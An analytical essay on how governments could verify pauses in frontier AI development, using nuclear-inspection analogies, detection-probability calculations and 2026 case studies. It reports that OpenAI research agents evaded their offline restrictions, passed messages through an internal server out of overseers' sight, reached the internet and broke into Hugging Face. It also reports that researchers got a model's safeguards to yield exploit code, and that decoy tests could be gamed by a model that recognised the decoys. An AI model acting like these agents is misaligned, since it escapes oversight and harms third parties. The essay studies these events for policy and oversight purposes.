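Inspectors with complete access to an AI company would still have to interpret uncertain evidence, and two governments might interpret it differently. For example, Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered this very weak evidence, because staff answered with little thought and faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount.

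### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year and Washington wanted seven. An essay in War on the Rocks, a magazine about security policy, argues that both numbers were political rather than technical judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, given that every visit was also an opportunity to spy.

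Seismology couldn't settle the matter, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose 100 tremors a year were ambiguous, and inspectors picked which ones to visit at random. If one tremor was a secret test, three visits would have a 3% chance of finding it and seven would have a 7% chance. If ten were secret tests, the chances of finding at least one would be 27% and 53%. Real inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious tremors and done better. Seven visits give better odds than three, but a president would still have to judge whether 53% was enough, and a general secretary whether four more visits were too many.

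Washington had asked for about twenty inspections a few years earlier, and it reduced its demand partly because seismologists had become better at identifying explosions. But the two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which both countries continued until the early 1990s. Negotiators on AI could reach a similar compromise, limiting the large training runs that are easy to detect and leaving out post-training and research.

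### The chance of catching a violation in time

If inspectors have an independent chance *p* of discovering a violation each month, the chance that they discover it within *n* months is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If monitoring has a 10% chance of detecting a violation each month, the chance of discovery is 47% after six months, 72% after a year and 92% after two years. Weak monitoring can therefore be adequate if the violation takes long enough.

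Inspectors also have to make a discovery early enough for governments to respond. If the breakout time is B months and governments need R months to respond, a discovery is useful only in the first B − R months. The table assumes that governments want a year, the response time used in the September proposal for a breakout limit.

| Monthly chance of discovery | Breakout in 18 months | Breakout in 24 months | Breakout in 36 months |
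|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 22% | 38% |
| 5% | 26% | 46% | 71% |
| 10% | 47% | 72% | 92% |
| 20% | 74% | 93% | 99.5% |

If the breakout time is a year or less, every entry is zero, however good the inspectors are. For a 90% chance of a timely discovery, inspectors need about a 9% chance of discovery each month if breakout takes three years, but 32% if it takes 18 months. So governments that limit AI well below the dangerous level can accept less intrusive inspections.

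Combining several sources of evidence can substantially raise the chance of discovery. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance of discovery each month, whistleblowers 5% and foreign intelligence 3%, all independent. Together they have a 17% chance each month, or 89% over a year, compared with 72% over a year for the inspectors alone.

The weak point is the assumption that each month is independent. A violator who has found a gap in the monitoring can use it every month, and Anthropic's logging gap lasted eleven months. If there is a 30% chance that such a gap exists and hides the violation completely, the chance of discovery cannot exceed 70%, even after ten years. Inspectors would then gain more from adding a new kind of check than from repeating the old ones.

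#### How much is enough?

A lower chance of discovery may be enough to deter a violation than to guarantee a response. Suppose a country would gain G by cheating successfully and lose L if others caught it in time, and the chance of that is P. It expects to lose by cheating when:

P > G / (G + L)

If the gain from an undetected violation equals the loss from being caught, any chance of detection above 50% should deter the violation. If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance has to exceed 90%.

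Nobody can measure G, the gain from cheating, and governments disagree about it for the same reasons they disagree about AI. A leader who thinks superintelligence would bring permanent dominance might accept almost any risk of being caught, while modest inspections would be enough to deter one who thinks it would probably kill everyone and so sees little to gain from cheating. The two could disagree about whether the same inspection report was reassuring.

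Governments could also choose an agreement that gives them less reason to cheat. War on the Rocks considers one in which the United States and China would declare training runs above a certain size and let each other monitor them, with no cap on capability. Each side would get some warning, and both could continue development. This suits countries that don't expect a small lead to last, but a leader that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to give its rival any warning.

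### Secrecy against assurance

A country that wants more certainty about its rival usually has to reveal more about itself. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access that shows a country is complying can also reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a war. The problem is worst where permitted and prohibited work happen in the same place. Missile silos are fairly easy to check from a distance, but a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who examines it may learn valuable secrets unrelated to weapons.

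AI data centres fall between these cases. They are large and visible, but the same cluster may be used to serve customers, train models and analyse intelligence. An inspector who checks the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and which sites do military work.

One answer is to let inspectors confirm a fact without seeing anything else. Choussat and Khoja point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for decades. The host could cover the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design. War on the Rocks calls for AI monitoring to have the same property, which it calls filterability, and for the inspected country to be able to verify what the inspectors have collected and kept. It is still a matter of conjecture whether this is possible against a capable state.

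*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes tools that would check narrow claims, for example that certain chips run only inference, while keeping the weights and data secret. Amodo is building a pilot system that recomputes samples of a model's work on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such tools and publishes the results, including failures.

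Even narrow reports can reveal more than intended. A series of them could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when a rival combines them with satellite images and hiring records. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. But if a country withholds more information to prevent this, opponents of the agreement at home and abroad can point to the remaining doubt and demand closer checks.

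Choussat and Khoja reply that companies have fewer secrets left to protect than they think. Researchers move between companies, publish their work and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat systems that many colleagues can read. Foreign governments can bribe or threaten employees, hack networks, and plant spyware in hardware. They expect that if one country raced ahead, its methods would soon leak to its rival anyway.

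This is partly right. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that Chinese developers have already closed about half of the gap by learning from American models and methods, though not all of that learning was theft. The other half still has value, and Anthropic evidently thinks so, since it keeps its architecture even from METR's six evaluators, although it may be more worried about American competitors than about China. Thieves also have to work for each secret and may get old or incomplete information, whereas an inspector with full access could see new methods as soon as researchers recorded them.

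Leaked methods matter for the agreement itself because they shorten the breakout time. Suppose whole-lab inspection doubles the monthly chance of discovery from 5% to 10%, but the methods inspectors learn cut their own country's breakout time from 36 months to 24. By the table above, the chance of discovering a violation in that country in time rises only from 71% to 72%. Showing inspectors the purpose and size of each job, but not the methods, might keep most of the benefit of inspection, but they could not tell whether a training run used a prohibited algorithm.

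## Observed cases: training pauses, delays and a forced withdrawal

No government has yet placed inspectors inside a rival country's AI companies, but three cases from 2026 give some evidence about how easily a developer can stop and restart frontier work, and how little outsiders can see when it does. OpenAI paused training after its agents attacked another company, the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, and Anthropic later postponed a training run.

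### OpenAI's pauses

In May 2026, OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning and intended many of the agents to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these agents got around both restrictions through an internal server that supplied them with software. On May 12, one agent left a note on the server asking the others for a missing file. The agents gradually began using the server as a message board, and on May 26 one of them used it to reach the internet.

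An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with a server outage in early July did not realise how serious it was. They rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted their hacking tests. The agents had a new board by July 8. Many were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Agents looked for answers elsewhere, and on July 11 they broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The law firm Holland & Knight says about 1,200 agents escaped.

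OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, eight days after the break-in. The company already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but had not applied them to these tests. It later found that the current version of these monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

OpenAI then isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible, an unreleased one about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. It also stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet, then let the jobs resume one by one. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold.

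OpenAI began a second set of pauses because a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework, as the company announced on August 7 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI had also voluntarily told the government that it would delay the release.

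The pauses ended quickly. OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28, after a hold of at least ten days, counting from the August 18 announcement. If the hold began on July 20, when OpenAI traced the attack to its own models, it lasted 39 days. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and announced that the company would release the model soon.

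OpenAI justified going ahead by saying that its safeguards had improved. In tests with decoy targets, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in 56% of the time and Astra never did, though a model that recognised the decoys would get the same score as Astra. Crossing the company's highest threshold led to stricter security and a few weeks' delay rather than a lasting halt. OpenAI also planned to rewrite the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Because OpenAI can change its own thresholds, a rival government could hardly rely on them.

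Outsiders had few ways to confirm any of this. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the agents' misbehaviour, and the security firm CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's account of the attack. By OpenAI's description, these reviews covered the incident but not the pauses. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that the public did not yet have enough detail to judge the new security measures. Smaller training runs continued throughout, so even measuring the data centres' power use would not have shown whether the large runs had stopped.

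OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. The new monitoring will continue after the pauses and uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the company received a letter from the US government ordering it to stop foreign nationals from using either model, whether they were abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*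 (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

A report by researchers at Amazon triggered the order. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that much weaker models could do the same, and that every model the company tested reproduced the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order did not take this ability away from anyone, because other models that had it were still available.

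Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The most likely legal basis was a 2018 export-control law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. Officials had often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but never one this broad. A secret order makes a poor threshold because other developers cannot learn from it what would trigger a similar order.

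Anthropic withdrew the models from users but must have kept the weights, because the same models came back three weeks later with an extra safeguard. By the company's account, the order applied only to foreign nationals, so American employees could keep using the models for research. Customers also kept whatever the models had written for them in the three days before the order. Of the stages ranked by how hard they are to reverse, the government had undone the sale of access but none of the stages before it.

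Anthropic and the government spent the next two weeks reviewing the report and improving the safeguards. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and CAISI tested it. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the order. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and a significant amount of computing power for testing and research.

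Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI had meanwhile been asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

This stoppage was much easier to confirm than a pause in training, because any customer could try to use the models and fail. But only people inside Anthropic could see whether the company was still using them.

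The cost is hard to estimate. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that similar orders could follow and seriously harm its reputation, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The forecasting company FutureSearch calculated that the end of the ban raised its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value from about $627 billion towards $720 billion, while its median estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. This is only one outside forecast, but it suggests a longer or repeated ban would have worried investors more than the 19-day ban did.

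### Anthropic's postponed training run

Anthropic had planned to start pre-training its next model in November 2026 but, without any government order, postponed the start by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Amodei denied that a particular incident prompted the decision and will wait longer if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by January, according to Teknofilo's *Anthropic retrasa el entrenamiento de su próxima IA para mejorar su seguridad*. The company wants to protect its model weights better from theft and make its models behave more reliably. It is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and oversight work, while smaller experiments continue.

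A postponement is harder to verify than a halt, because a run postponed to January looks the same from outside as one always planned for January. METR's evaluators inside Anthropic may be able to tell whether the run has begun, but they would need old planning documents to establish when it was originally due. It will also be unclear how much the postponement has set Anthropic back until the run starts, and perhaps afterwards, since some of the safety work might have been necessary anyway.

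Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day rule. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that is a new step up in capability, its researchers will not use that model to make later models more capable. During that time, the model can help with safety work once the company considers it safe for internal use. The rule gives staff some time to find a model's faults before they rely on its ideas. But even if every new model triggered the rule, Anthropic could still complete 26 generations a year, so it is far looser than the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei wants for the whole industry.

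The company has also signalled to investors that it will not go much further alone. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators even if its rivals did not, but wanted any other pacing to apply to the whole industry. In his reading, Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. The later six-week delay goes slightly beyond that position.

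### Short pauses and long halts

| Case | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause | Attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Very little |
| OpenAI's largest run | The attack, and Astra's hacking ability | One large reinforcement learning run | 10 to 39 days | Very little |
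| US order to Anthropic | Report of a way round the safeguards | All customers' access to two models | 19 days | That access had ended, but not internal use |
| Anthropic's postponement | No single incident | Pre-training of the next model | At least six weeks | Perhaps whether the run has begun |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | A new step up in capability | Use of the new model in capabilities research | 14 days per model | Perhaps the records, with access inside the company |

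Developers can evidently delay a large training run for weeks and then start it, and a government can cut off users' access to a model within hours. Two companies went through such interruptions without losing their models or their ability to continue. This is good evidence that a short halt is technically feasible and that a leading company can survive one.

These pauses are much weaker evidence about a long halt that rivals would also have to observe. Even the six-week postponement is less than half of the 93 days by which the best closed model led the best open-weight one in December. None of the pauses depended on a competitor stopping too, and a company could end its own pause whenever it judged its safeguards good enough. OpenAI also needed better security before it could release Astra, so part of the delay served its commercial interests. A company that paused for two weeks to fix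 its own systems did not have to decide whether to wait three years while a rival caught up, and neither company had to convince a suspicious foreign government that it had really stopped.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control at length:

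1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this.

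The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and wrote that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

The first three layers address the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had monitors that would have worked but did not run them on the relevant tests, and an outside auditor might have noticed. But none of the layers limits how capable a model may be or how fast a company may build it. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

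Trump called the accord "morally binding". In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former CFIUS official objected that nothing in the document legally compels the companies to change their behaviour or alters their commercial incentives. CFIUS reviews foreign investment in the United States for security risks, and by law the agreements it negotiates must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. Its lawyers would strike out the accord's statement that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, because nobody could prove a breach. By the official's reading, the accord uses "will" only where the companies promise to meet.

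That is slightly harsh, since the signatories also wrote that their companies were committed to the controls. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they did not establish a common auditor or testing method. One company could hire a demanding evaluator and another a lenient one, and both could truthfully report that they had kept the accord.

### Antitrust law

The companies' regular meetings could become a legal problem if participants discussed slowing AI development. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that courts often apply a "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits against the harm to competition. But they condemn some agreements whatever the reasons for them, including agreements between competitors simply to restrict output. A court could treat a joint promise to slow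 AI development as one of these.

Concern for safety might not be a defence under antitrust law. Holland & Knight cites a 1978 Supreme Court case about a professional society that had forbidden engineers to compete on price. The engineers argued that cheap work would endanger the public, and they lost. The firm thinks a court would view companies much more favourably if they funded safety research together while each set its own timetable. That would be legally safer but would not pace development, because every company could still go as fast as it liked. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects some joint research, would help only partly.

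Antitrust law may be one reason all the pauses so far were decisions by a single company or by the government. If the chief executives of three companies agree to wait six weeks, they may break the law, but if each company decides separately to wait, there is no agreement for a court to condemn. It would also be awkward for companies to check one another, because they would have to share their development plans with competitors. Outside evaluators could avoid this by reporting only whether each company had kept its commitment, and Holland & Knight points out that a company can let evaluators in without coordinating with anyone.

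Amodei accepted in September that some useful forms of coordination would need government mediation or antitrust waivers. Congress could remove the antitrust obstacle by passing an exemption or by imposing the limits itself. Antitrust law is therefore a serious barrier to a voluntary slowdown among American companies, but not to one required by statute or treaty.

### The hotline with China

The United States and China have so far agreed to far less than a treaty limiting AI. According to Amodei, the White House took steps around a state visit in September 2026 to establish a hotline with China for reporting incidents and to encourage further cooperation. He welcomed this but argued that the United States should keep its export controls.

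A hotline would let one government warn the other about an accident, such as escaped agents attacking the other country's systems. The warning could keep the accident from being mistaken for a deliberate attack. But officials can only pass on what somebody has noticed and is willing to report. OpenAI took nine days to connect the break-in at Hugging Face with its own agents, and during that time American officials would have had nothing to tell Beijing.

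A hotline also would not help either side check what the other was training. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set one up in June 1963, but it did not help settle their dispute over inspections of underground nuclear tests.
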